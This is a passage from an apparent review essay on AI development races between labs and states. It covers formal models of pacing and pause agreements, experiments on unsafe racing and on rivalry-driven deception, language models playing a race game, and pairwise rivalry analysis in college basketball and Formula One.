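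With the same numbers as before, their formula puts the longest lag at which pacing can survive at 1.1 years for a hazard of 2.2%, 6.3 years for 3% and 16 years for 4%. Above 5%, pacing can survive any lag. The inputs are invented, so the exact lengths mean little, but pacing is clearly most fragile when the danger is only just great enough to justify it. With a lag, racing is also an equilibrium at every hazard, even above 5%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator follow their internal progress, such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

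Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* models firms that cannot start again once they have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because each knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news removes that equilibrium, but each firm would then like to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped. Development therefore overshoots the safe stopping point, by a margin that shrinks as news gets faster.

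They then add distrust, so each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever the danger. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. When trust is high, two firms that are both willing to stop will very probably do so. At intermediate trust, a small increase in transparency can do harm, because each firm then loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. A large increase removes this harm. A partial measure, such as quarterly reports on internal models, might therefore be worse than nothing for two firms that only partly trust each other.

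Checking on a rival also costs money. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause, one of them six months behind the other. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress by absorbing the leader's advances. As the gap closes there is less to absorb, so a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The leader has that long to notice and respond. If it had less time, the countries would need closer monitoring, and the agreement fails once that monitoring costs more than either country gains from cooperating.

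That time shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep adding computing power, which would speed up any secret project. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years, and the agreement becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures depend on assumed costs and payoffs, but the reasoning is general. Restraint is harder to police between closely matched rivals, and an agreement that works today may fail later even if the relationship doesn't change.

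### The prize and the shared danger

Secrecy matters only if a developer has something to gain by getting ahead. Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* breaks down that gain for three labs going through a "takeoff period", which begins with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to put into making models more capable. A lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have.

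Slowing down gives safety research more time, so another month of delay usually lowers the total danger. A racing lab accepts the month only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π,

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of everything at stake, and κ the advantage of a head start. A common rule that sets one research share for all the labs, chosen to maximise their combined payoff, would accept the month for a reduction of only *r*.

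The difference has two causes. A lab counts only the damage to itself, which is one third of the total when there are three labs, and this turns *r* into *Nr*. A lab can also take the prize from its rivals by arriving earlier, but the labs as a group gain nothing from this, since one of them wins the prize anyway. Gan uses three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a prize worth half the total, and a κ of 0.075, which means that a lab a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins the prize 55% of the time. A racing lab then demands a reduction of 8.3% for each month of delay, including 7.5 points from the contest for the prize.

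The model gives these results:

| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
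| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The values in the first row are assumptions, not estimates from evidence. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how fast developers really race. It shows how much slower development would be under a common rule if the scenario were right, and how strong the contest must be to produce the assumed speed.

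The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If full-speed development carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the research share under the common rule rises from 0.06% to 0.72%. The coordinated takeoff then lasts about 48 months instead of 69, by Gan's formula for arrival dates. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months, the coordinated one lasts 84. Making a head start half as valuable cuts the racing labs' research share from 50% to 8%, and making it twice as valuable raises the share to 95%, the maximum the model allows.

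The exercise fails under some assumptions. Below a full-speed risk of about 11.8%, no value of κ makes racing labs choose the assumed 50%, because impatience and disregard for others' losses are enough to push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk of catastrophe are 5 to 10%, although those estimates are not conditional on a full-speed takeoff. If nobody learned anything from safety research, delay would only prolong the danger, and even the common rule would not slow the labs down.

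The share of the danger that comes from the contest also depends on the order in which Gan removes two causes: the contest itself and each lab's failure to take full account of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39% of the original gap. The average is 65%, and it falls to 44% in the 25% scenario. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other, so neither percentage can be read as the contest's contribution alone.

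As the table shows, each lab races harder when there are more labs, because it has more rivals to take the prize from and considers a smaller share of the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar result, but they divide fixed resources among more firms, whereas each new lab in Gan's model brings its own computing power. If each new lab also brings a separate danger, research shares may fall as labs are added, but total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

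In Gan's model, the race would end if every lab published its capability findings immediately, because all would work from the same frontier and nobody could get ahead. Each lab's research would also change the danger and the arrival date for everyone, so each lab would have the same reason for caution as the industry as a whole and would slow to the pace of the common rule. Armstrong and colleagues found that openness usually makes a race more dangerous, but in their model, openness lets teams see how capable a rival is without letting them use its discoveries. Real publication would fall short of Gan's ideal because labs delay releases and keep some research private, which restores part of the head start, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

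### What one lab can achieve alone

Gan also holds one lab to a slower pace and lets the other two respond:

| Restrained lab's research share | Each rival's research share | Probability of catastrophe | Probability if the same limit bound all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In each case the single lab achieves between 27% and 30% of the reduction in risk that a common limit would bring. Part of this comes from the rivals, which slow down from 50% without having promised to. But when one of three labs restrains itself slightly, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab keeps without it. If the prize is worth less, they speed up. Gan's baseline sets the prize at exactly three times that amount, so a small change in the assumptions could decide which way rivals respond.

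Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. The Accord sets no limit on speed, so in the model it does not slow the race. It could reduce risk by making labs do more safety research. If every lab raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would also race harder, putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, because each month of delay would now matter less. With the same share of computing power going to safety, a common rule on speed would cut the risk to 4%.

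This is a reasonable verdict on an agreement that does not mention speed, though the model does not cover how well audits catch dangerous models. Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge on speed would fail, since each lab would gain by breaking it. That conclusion depends on labs choosing their speed only once. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can retaliate, which makes pacing possible without a law when the hazard is high enough. The underlying disagreement is about whether developers would notice a broken pledge in time. Audits could help them notice, but only if rivals learned the results, which the Accord does not require anyone to publish.

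### Sharing discoveries to keep a rival out

A leader can also offer its rival something in return for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states whose research produces discoveries at random. Each discovery brings some immediate benefit and might be "transformative AI", which gives the winner a lasting advantage and imposes a lasting cost on the loser. Research also causes accidents that harm both sides.

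Under the deal, the laggard stops its own research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the agreement, both race. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for research, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first, and fewer accidents happen because only one side is experimenting.

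When each discovery brings little immediate benefit, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up even without a deal. When the immediate benefits and the final prize are both large, the deal may work only if the laggard is neither too close nor too far behind. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the two states can agree only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to keep racing, and if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to keep sharing. If losing the race is only a quarter as bad, the leader won't share however close the laggard is, so higher stakes can make a deal possible.

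The leader could offer the laggard money, but then its lead would keep growing. Once the laggard was no longer a threat, the leader would stop paying. A laggard that foresees this won't agree. Sharing technology instead keeps the laggard close enough to re-enter the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. Payments work in some other cases, such as when discoveries come slowly.

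The deal can hold even when monitoring is poor. In one version of the model, the laggard can do research in secret, but under some conditions its cost and the risk of an accident that reveals it outweigh the small chance of winning. In another version, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares one on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but it breaks down if a run of bad luck leaves the leader with nothing to share.

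Stafford and Trager's example is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons. The first American and Soviet draft only prohibited the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them objected, including some that American intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade, and the final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. The history fits the model, but it is one case, and many of these countries also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. Such bargains are also risky. Stafford and Trager cite evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. An AI developer that shared "safe" discoveries would likewise struggle to keep them separate from the dangerous ones.

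### What could differ from one pair to another

None of these models can show that it matters which developers are paired, because the firms or states in them differ only in that one may be ahead, better informed or better equipped. The profit formula in *Racing to Ruin* even "treats rivals anonymously", as Fudenberg and Koh put it. But several quantities that are a single number in each model could in reality differ from one pair of developers to another.

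The size of the gap between two developers can affect whether they cooperate. A leader might have good reason to bargain with a rival two steps behind but none to bargain with one far behind, even if it felt the same about both. The models disagree about which gaps are best for restraint. In Gan's model of two countries, a wide gap makes cheating easier to catch, but in Stafford and Trager's model it can remove the leader's reason to cooperate. Restraint therefore may not simply rise or fall as the gap widens.

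Visibility can also vary between pairs, and one developer may see more of its rival's work than the rival sees of its own. If two companies admit the same outside evaluator, or researchers often move between them, each may learn within weeks that the other has secretly sped up. A third company may not find out until the model is released. A developer may also trust one rival to stop in an emergency but doubt that another would.

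Greater harm from a rival's progress can make restraint harder or easier to sustain, depending on whether a firm also gains more from its own progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, with a hazard of 3%, more direct competition means that a gain in capability brings in more profit and takes more from the rival. If α rises from 0.07 to 0.20 and β from 0.03 to 0.16, the net gain from advancing together stays at 0.04, but the longest lag at which pacing survives falls from 17 years to 2. Two developers that sell coding tools to the same customers would therefore find restraint harder than two that serve different markets. But if only β rises, from 0.06 to 0.08 with α at 0.10, the longest lag increases from 6.3 years to 8.8. The threat of a race is then a better deterrent, because a rival's progress hurts more while a firm gains nothing extra by getting ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues'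 model, by contrast, greater enmity, meaning a greater dislike of losing, never makes anyone more careful.

Some differences of this kind would not be pair effects. A company's secrecy toward everyone would produce a receiver effect. A company whose only income comes from selling AI models loses more from any competitor's progress than Google does, which could produce a sender effect.

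## Experiments and role-playing simulations of a race

In the models by Fudenberg and Koh, firms speed up or slow down in response to a rival's actions. Experiments can show whether people behave that way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid strangers to race in pairs online, each playing a company developing a new technology.

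### A race between strangers

In each round, both participants chose Safe or Unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 point each, two Unsafe players earned 2 each, and if the choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Every race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

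Players who chose Unsafe risked a setback at the end of the race that would wipe out everything they had earned in it. Only a winner, or either player after a tie, faced this risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

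These rules give the following average earnings, in points, to players who make the same choice throughout:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 |

When the maximum setback risk is 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the opponent does, and two Unsafe players earn slightly more than two Safe ones. At 60% and 90%, a player who must choose Safe or Unsafe for the whole race does best by matching the opponent, as in the assurance game. But participants could change course every round, which made it harder to keep playing Safe. A single Unsafe step in an otherwise Safe race is enough to win the whole prize, and in a nine-round race it carries a setback risk of only 10%, even if the maximum is 90%.

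Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and people's general attitude to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. To measure that attitude, they first asked each participant to pick one of six gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70 points.

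Neither prediction held. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, and those who had picked bold gambles raced no more than the others. In the 10% version, which the experimenters added after seeing their first results, the figure was 64%. The difference is not statistically significant in the analysis that adjusts for the pairing of participants and for their age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk.

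### Answering the opponent's last move

The experimenters then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. Among participants who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move (the regression coefficient is 0.607, and *e* to the power 0.607 is about 1.8). For example, a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would become 65%. Among those who had just chosen Unsafe, the odds were 2.7 times as high, although the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance.

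The size of the effect depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis gives each pair its own usual level of Unsafe play, and its multiplier is only 1.3, which just misses statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). This analysis measures how people responded to the latest move and leaves out any lasting difference between pairs that early retaliation may have created. The experimenters paired people at random, so habitual racers should not have met each other more often than by chance. People therefore probably did react to their opponents, but the reaction to any single move may be weaker than a multiplier of 1.8. Most of the variation in people's choices remains unexplained in both analyses.

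Participants' choices depended more on their opponent's moves than on their own appetite for risk. The two players were strangers, so this behaviour did not come from an existing relationship. Each participant met only one opponent, so the data cannot show how they would have treated someone else. The experiment does suggest how two players with no history could come to look like bitter rivals. One early Unsafe choice may provoke another and lead the pair to race to the end, while a similar pair stays calm.

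Participants also saw their opponent's full position after each round, including progress, earnings and accumulated risk. A developer usually learns much less about a rival's unreleased models, and learns it later.

### Whether falling behind makes people less careful

The title of the paper says that falling behind drives unsafe development. The evidence for this is a coefficient of −0.296 for each step by which a participant was ahead. It means that a one-step lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and that being one step behind raised them by about a third. But the coefficient describes only participants whose last round had been Safe on both sides. Adding the other terms of the same regression gives a different answer for each situation:

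| Choices in the previous round | Odds of choosing Unsafe with a one-step lead, compared with being level |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 0.74 times |
| Only the opponent Unsafe | 0.92 times |
| Only the participant Unsafe | 1.19 times |
| Both Unsafe | 1.23 times |

Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again, mainly because the interaction term (+0.466) outweighs the coefficient on race position (−0.296). The simpler regressions in Fernández Domingos and Han, which estimate a single effect of race position for everyone, show no sign that people who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. The −0.296 estimate is also fragile, since it is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048) and shrinks to −0.238 (*p* = 0.11) when the analysis leaves out each participant's first-round choice.

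Another difficulty is that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes both experimenters, calculates from the same data that winners chose Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. The leaders are therefore partly people who like to race, and comparing them with laggards mixes the effect of being ahead or behind with the habits that put players there. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would separate the two. Without that, the experiment cannot settle whether a laggard takes more risks or holds back, a question on which the formal models disagree.

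### Why copying a rival can pay

To interpret their results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model like the earlier one by Han and colleagues, in which players imitate those who earn more. The model has four strategies. One always chooses Safe, and another always chooses Unsafe. The third starts with Safe and the fourth with Unsafe, and both then copy the opponent's last move.

When players reliably imitate others who do better, always choosing Unsafe prevails at a maximum risk of 10%. Opening with Unsafe and then copying the opponent prevails at 60%, and opening with Safe and then copying prevails at 90%. Always choosing Safe never does well, because an opponent can beat it with one Unsafe step. According to Pham and colleagues, the model predicts Unsafe play of 99%, 98% and 2% in the three versions, but participants chose Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. To bring the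 predictions closer to these results, the experimenters had to make imitation very unreliable, so that a player who earns 50 points more than another is imitated 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With that much noise, the model fits the broad pattern, but this fit is weak evidence that participants followed these strategies.

The careful copier's success at 90% also depends on a peculiar rule that the loser of the race escapes the setback. Against an opponent who always chooses Unsafe, the copier finishes half a step behind and loses, but earns 16.6 points on average. Two players who both race from the start earn 6.8 each. Real developers that fall behind can have accidents too, and the experiment leaves out the shared danger that is the main reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

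### When the opponent is a known rival

Unlike these participants, companies that compete for years have a history with each other. In *Whatever It Takes to Win*, Kilduff, Galinsky and colleagues (2016) tested whether such a history changes how people compete. They define rivalry as a relationship that makes competing against a particular opponent matter more than the material stakes justify. One side can feel it without the other. It tends to grow between competitors who are similar, meet often and finish close together, as was already known from college basketball.

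In their first experiment, 70 students at Ohio State University each played an online game with a computer program presented as a student from another university. Some participants believed this student attended the University of Michigan, Ohio State's old rival, and the others believed it was Berkeley or Virginia, which have a similar academic standing. Of the game's two options, one paid the participant 80 cents and the counterpart 40, and the other did the reverse. Only the participant knew which was which. The participant then told the counterpart which option would pay the counterpart more, and could lie to earn more.

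The second experiment used a more businesslike scenario, in which each of 101 adults played the owner of a car dealership selling a used piece of equipment to another dealer in the same town. The seller had an offer of $25,000 from someone else and earned a bonus for a higher price, which created a temptation to exaggerate that offer. Half of the participants read that the two dealers had been closely matched competitors for 20 years. The others read that the second dealership was new and had not yet competed directly with theirs.

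In the third, 243 adults thought of a real person from their own lives, who was a rival, a competitor they felt no rivalry toward or an acquaintance. They then imagined negotiating the same sale with that person. In all three experiments, more people deceived a rival:

| Experiment | Deceived a rival | Deceived a non-rival competitor or counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Students from other universities | 50% | 12% |
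| Car dealers with or without a history | 56% | 33% |
| Competitors from participants' own lives | 47% | 25% |

In the third experiment, 19% deceived an acquaintance and 25% deceived an ordinary competitor, which is not a significant difference. Rivalry therefore increased deception much more than competition alone did. In the student experiment, neither dislike of the other university nor the perceived material stakes explained the result. People who thought of a rival in the third experiment cared more about their status and self-worth relative to that person, though they did not feel more threatened. That concern led them to focus more on winning and less on how they won.

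The exact percentages are uncertain because the experiments were small. In the student result, 12 of the 24 people who faced Michigan lied, compared with 5 of the 41 who faced the other universities. These counts leave out participants whom Kilduff and colleagues excluded for suspecting that the counterpart was not real. In the two negotiation experiments, most of the increase in deception came from indirect deception, such as hinting at several buyers, rather than false figures.

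The car-dealer experiment is the best evidence that a relationship between two parties matters, because every car dealer faced the same fictional counterpart and only the history differed. Students from Michigan, by contrast, might attract lies from everybody (a receiver effect), and that experiment had no participants from a third university to check this. Similarly, a person's real-life rival might be somebody whom most people would treat badly. However, the car-dealer instructions told participants that they felt "a good deal of rivalry", so some may have acted as they thought the experimenters expected.

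Kilduff and colleagues also examined 2,788 matches in Serie A, Italy's top football league. Referees gave an average of 6.03 yellow cards and 0.50 red cards in matches between teams from the same city, compared with 4.25 and 0.33 in other matches. The difference remained after the analysis controlled for how many cards each team usually received and how many its opponents usually received against it. These controls remove much of the sender and receiver effects, leaving an effect specific to the pair. That effect could still reflect stricter refereeing in local derbies.

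These findings bear most directly on agreements between developers, although they come from individuals and sports teams rather than companies. If two developers promise to slow down, each relies on the other's reports about models that outsiders cannot see. A history of rivalry may make misleading reports more likely, and so make verification more important for that pair than for others. Lying in a negotiation is different from neglecting safety, and whether rivalry also makes people choose Unsafe more often is unknown. Kilduff and colleagues did not study a race in which moving faster reduced safety, and the race experiment included no known rivals.

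### Experts playing governments and companies

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the development of very powerful AI. In its basic form, two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Alphabet or Tencent. Each turn, every team allocates its researchers and computing power and takes up to two policy actions, openly or in secret. The facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice. An early description of the game, *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), lists its purposes as education and the search for plausible futures, so it was not designed as a controlled experiment.

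*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. At least 39 included people who worked on AI development or governance or were training to do so, and staff of AI companies played four of the games. When research was public, the company teams almost always raced. They often told governments how much safety mattered but neglected it themselves until the end of the game.

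In almost every game, the facilitators pointed out that a team that reached the most advanced AI could delay using it because of safety concerns, but no team ever did. Some groups paused at an earlier stage, and their games often ended better. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with large research resources was not.

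The failure to delay is striking because many of the players already worried about AI risks. But they had nothing real to lose, and the game gave each team conditions for winning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also designed the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments stepped in. The company teams' behavior is therefore poor evidence that real companies must race.

The alliances that players formed are the closest the game comes to showing differences between partners. American companies usually sided with the American government and Chinese companies with the Chinese one. Players on the two Chinese teams often planned their moves together as if they were one team, without being told to. American companies were more likely to go behind their government's back and often wanted something in return for cooperating, such as favourable regulation. In quite a few games, the trailing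 bloc attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. Katzke and Futerman cite this as one of the dangers that give states a reason for restraint.

These alliances show that players treated some partners differently from others, but they may reflect what the players, most of whom came from Europe and the United States, believed about China. The evidence consists of the impressions of three facilitators who helped create the game and wrote the analysis. They filled in a written report for only 17 of the 43 games. They describe recurring patterns but do not count how often each team broke promises to each of the others. A game with only two companies also cannot show whether a company would race against one competitor and cooperate with another.

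### Language models as competing developers

Computer programs can play many more races than people can. Pham and colleagues had language models play the game that Fernández Domingos and Han had designed, with copies of the same model on both sides. They compared the first five rounds with those of the human participants:

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
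| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but Pham and colleagues found that the opponent's last move was of little use in predicting its next choice. For people, that move was the most useful of the five facts the researchers used to predict the next choice. Among the models, Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to the human pattern.

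An opponent's last move can predict a player's choices even if the player isn't responding to it. Claude Opus 5, playing against a copy of itself, chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. The other copy did the same, so each copy's last move seemed to predict the other's next choice very well, but both may have been responding only to the level of risk. Similarly, two AI developers that slow down in the same month may be responding to each other or reacting separately to the same danger.

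Pham and colleagues also told the models what sort of executive ran their company. Changing the description from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. Among people, attitude to risk had made almost no difference. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because the description works as an instruction to the model, while the gambles measured people's existing preferences.

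The number of players had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. GPT-5-nano chose it 16% of the time in races among three copies, 27% among four and 22% among five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Gan, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, expect more racing when there are more players, but this experiment is a weak test of their models because the payoffs in each round also changed with the number of players.

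It is also unclear how well models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time. When they showed it the consequences of each choice for the current round, its share of Unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed. Larger models may understand the game much better, but sensible-looking moves do not prove that they do.

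Every model raced only against itself, so these results cannot show whether Claude would treat GPT differently from Gemini, or whether it would matter if the models knew whom they were facing. A tournament in which every model raced every other, with their names visible in some races and hidden in others, could test both. It still wouldn't show how the companies behind the models would act. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's caution in a game is no evidence that Anthropic will be cautious when OpenAI is about to release a stronger model.

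## Rivalries outside AI that have been measured pair by pair

Researchers have to observe the same competitors in many pairings to separate the effect of a particular pairing from the general tendencies of the two sides. They have done this with basketball teams, racing drivers, airlines and states.

### The social relations model

Psychologists developed the social relations model to study how the members of a group see and treat one another. It treats a rating of member *j* by member *i* as a sum:

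rating = group average + sender effect of *i* + receiver effect of *j* + pair effect of *i* toward *j* + error.

In *TripleR*, Schönbrodt, Back and Schmukle explain the model using liking as an example. Anna may like Ben because she likes almost everybody (a sender effect), because almost everybody likes him (a receiver effect), or because of something particular between them (a pair effect). From many ratings, the model estimates how much of the variance (a measure of how widely the ratings differ) comes from each source. For liking, sender effects typically account for 10 to 20% of the variance, receiver effects for about as much, and pair effects for 30 to 40%.

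The model works best with a round robin, in which everyone rates everyone else. Anna's ratings of other people then show how generous a rater she is, and other people's ratings of Ben show how popular he is.

Even in a round robin, a simple average can mislead slightly, because nobody rates themselves. A person whom everyone likes never gets to rate the most likeable member of the group, so that person's average comes out a little too low. The usual formula corrects for this. In a group of *n* people, let *R* be the average rating that someone gives, *C* the average that the same person receives, and *M* the average of all the ratings. The sender effect is then

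(*n* − 1) × [(*n* − 1)*R* + *C* − *nM*] / [*n*(*n* − 2)].

Kenny's *Mathematics of the SRM* includes a six-person example in which the first person gives an average of 5.4 and receives an average of 3.4, and the overall average is 4.1. Subtracting 4.1 from 5.4 gives a sender effect of 1.3, while the SRM formula gives 1.2.

A larger problem is that pair effects inflate the apparent differences between senders, and the inflation grows as groups get smaller. If Anna rates only three people and detests one of them, her average drops sharply and she looks like someone who dislikes people in general. In Kenny's example, the estimated sender effects have a variance of 1.77 for the full group of six, but the same data give 1.89 for groups of five and 2.11 for groups of four. A further correction brings all three figures down to 1.31.

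Missing ratings are also a problem in small groups. Schönbrodt and colleagues conclude from simulations that the results stay fairly accurate with one missing rating out of 12 in a group of four, or up to four out of 30 in a group of six. Their program fills each gap by assuming that the missing rating contains no pair effect, so pair effects look smaller than they are when many ratings are missing.

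Finally, the model needs more than one measurement of each pair. Suppose Anna gives Ben a 9 when the two general tendencies predict a 6. The extra three points could be a real pair effect, or Anna could have been in a good mood. Kenny recommends measuring the same thing in two ways or at two times. Whatever recurs counts as a pair effect, and the rest is error. When the raters are organisations, several people can answer for each one, and their agreement can be used to separate the pair effect from error.

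### College basketball

Kilduff, Elfenbein and Staw (2010), in *The Psychology of Rivalry*, applied the model to American college basketball. Just before the 2005–06 season, they surveyed student sportswriters at all 73 universities in the six major conferences (leagues). The writers rated how strongly their own team saw each other team in its conference as a rival, from 0 to 10. The analysis excluded two universities that sent only one response each. The other 71 supplied 778 directed ratings, each the average of at least two writers' answers. Players and coaches at 11 universities answered the same question, and their ratings closely matched the writers' (a correlation of 0.89).

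Pair effects accounted for half of the variance:

| Source | Share of the variance in rivalry |
|---|---|
| Sender effects | 4.6% |
| Receiver effects | 26.2% |
| Pair effects | 50.4% |
| Error | 18.7% |

In each of the six conferences, pair effects accounted for more of the variance than sender and receiver effects combined.

Oregon State's rating of the University of Oregon shows what such a pair effect looks like. Oregon State gave its neighbour the maximum of 10. Applying the formula to the published ratings of the ten teams in their conference, the Pac-10, breaks down this score and three others:

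| Rating | Score | Conference average | Sender effect | Receiver effect | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon by Oregon State | 10 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.6 |
| Oregon State by Oregon | 10 | 5.3 | 1.1 | −1.9 | 5.5 |
| Arizona by Oregon State | 8 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Oregon State by Arizona | 1.75 | 5.3 | 0.5 | −1.9 | −2.1 |

The remainder is the pair effect plus any error left after averaging several writers' ratings. Oregon State rated Arizona almost as high as Oregon, but mostly because Arizona was a strong team that everyone in the conference wanted to beat. Little remains once Arizona's receiver effect is subtracted. Oregon provoked other teams no more than average, so nearly half of the 10 it received from Oregon State is specific to that pair.

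The survey question may partly explain the very small sender share. Writers asked which teams are rivals will naturally compare their own team's opponents with one another, but they can't easily compare their team's general hostility with that of a team they don't cover. Asking AI companies' staff to name their main rivals would produce the same bias toward pair effects.

Teams were stronger rivals when they were close together, had similar status, had played each other more often and had split their past games evenly. Every 100 miles between two teams lowered the average pair effect by about 0.4 points, and being in the same state added 2.4. Location mattered most. Adding distance and a shared state to a regression that contained only the teams' identities explained an extra 32% of the variance in pair effects, and adding all the measures explained an extra 37%.

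Kilduff and colleagues emphasise history. Teams whose games over the decades had been evenly split were fierce rivals even if their recent games had not been close, which suggests that old contests have a lasting effect. This result is less secure than the one for location. In the regression that includes every measure, all-time evenness no longer has a clear effect, while evenness over the last three seasons does. A single survey also cannot show whether the games or the rivalry came first, since conferences may schedule more games between teams that are already rivals.

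Pair effects were largely mutual, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two sides (1 would be a perfect match). The two sides' raw ratings correlated at only 0.64, mainly because weak teams felt strong rivalry toward successful teams that felt little in return, as Oregon State did toward Arizona. A team's record over the last three seasons correlated at 0.82 with how much rivalry it provoked in general.

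If AI developers resembled these teams, the three American front-runners would be especially strong rivals, since their models are similar and they often overtake one another. But that applies to all three pairs, so it would not explain why one pair got along worse than the others. Every other company would also feel rivalry toward whichever one was ahead.

Teams played only slightly differently against opponents they felt more rivalry toward. In 563 games from the following season, an increase of one standard deviation in rivalry (about 2.3 points on the scale) went with a 1% drop in points scored per possession and 4% more blocked shots, which are signs of harder defending. Rivalry had no clear relation to steals. Kilduff and colleagues think strict rules and players' high motivation in every game left little room for a larger effect. The 50% figure therefore describes how teams saw each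 other, and pair effects could account for much less of how they played.

### Collisions in Formula One

Piezunka, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Escalation of competition into conflict in competitive networks of Formula One drivers*, measured conduct directly by counting collisions between drivers. They listed every pair of drivers in each of 732 races between 1970 and 2014, which gave 193,395 cases. In 506 of these, or about one in 380, the two drivers collided and at least one was out of the race. They did not count crashes involving more than two cars.

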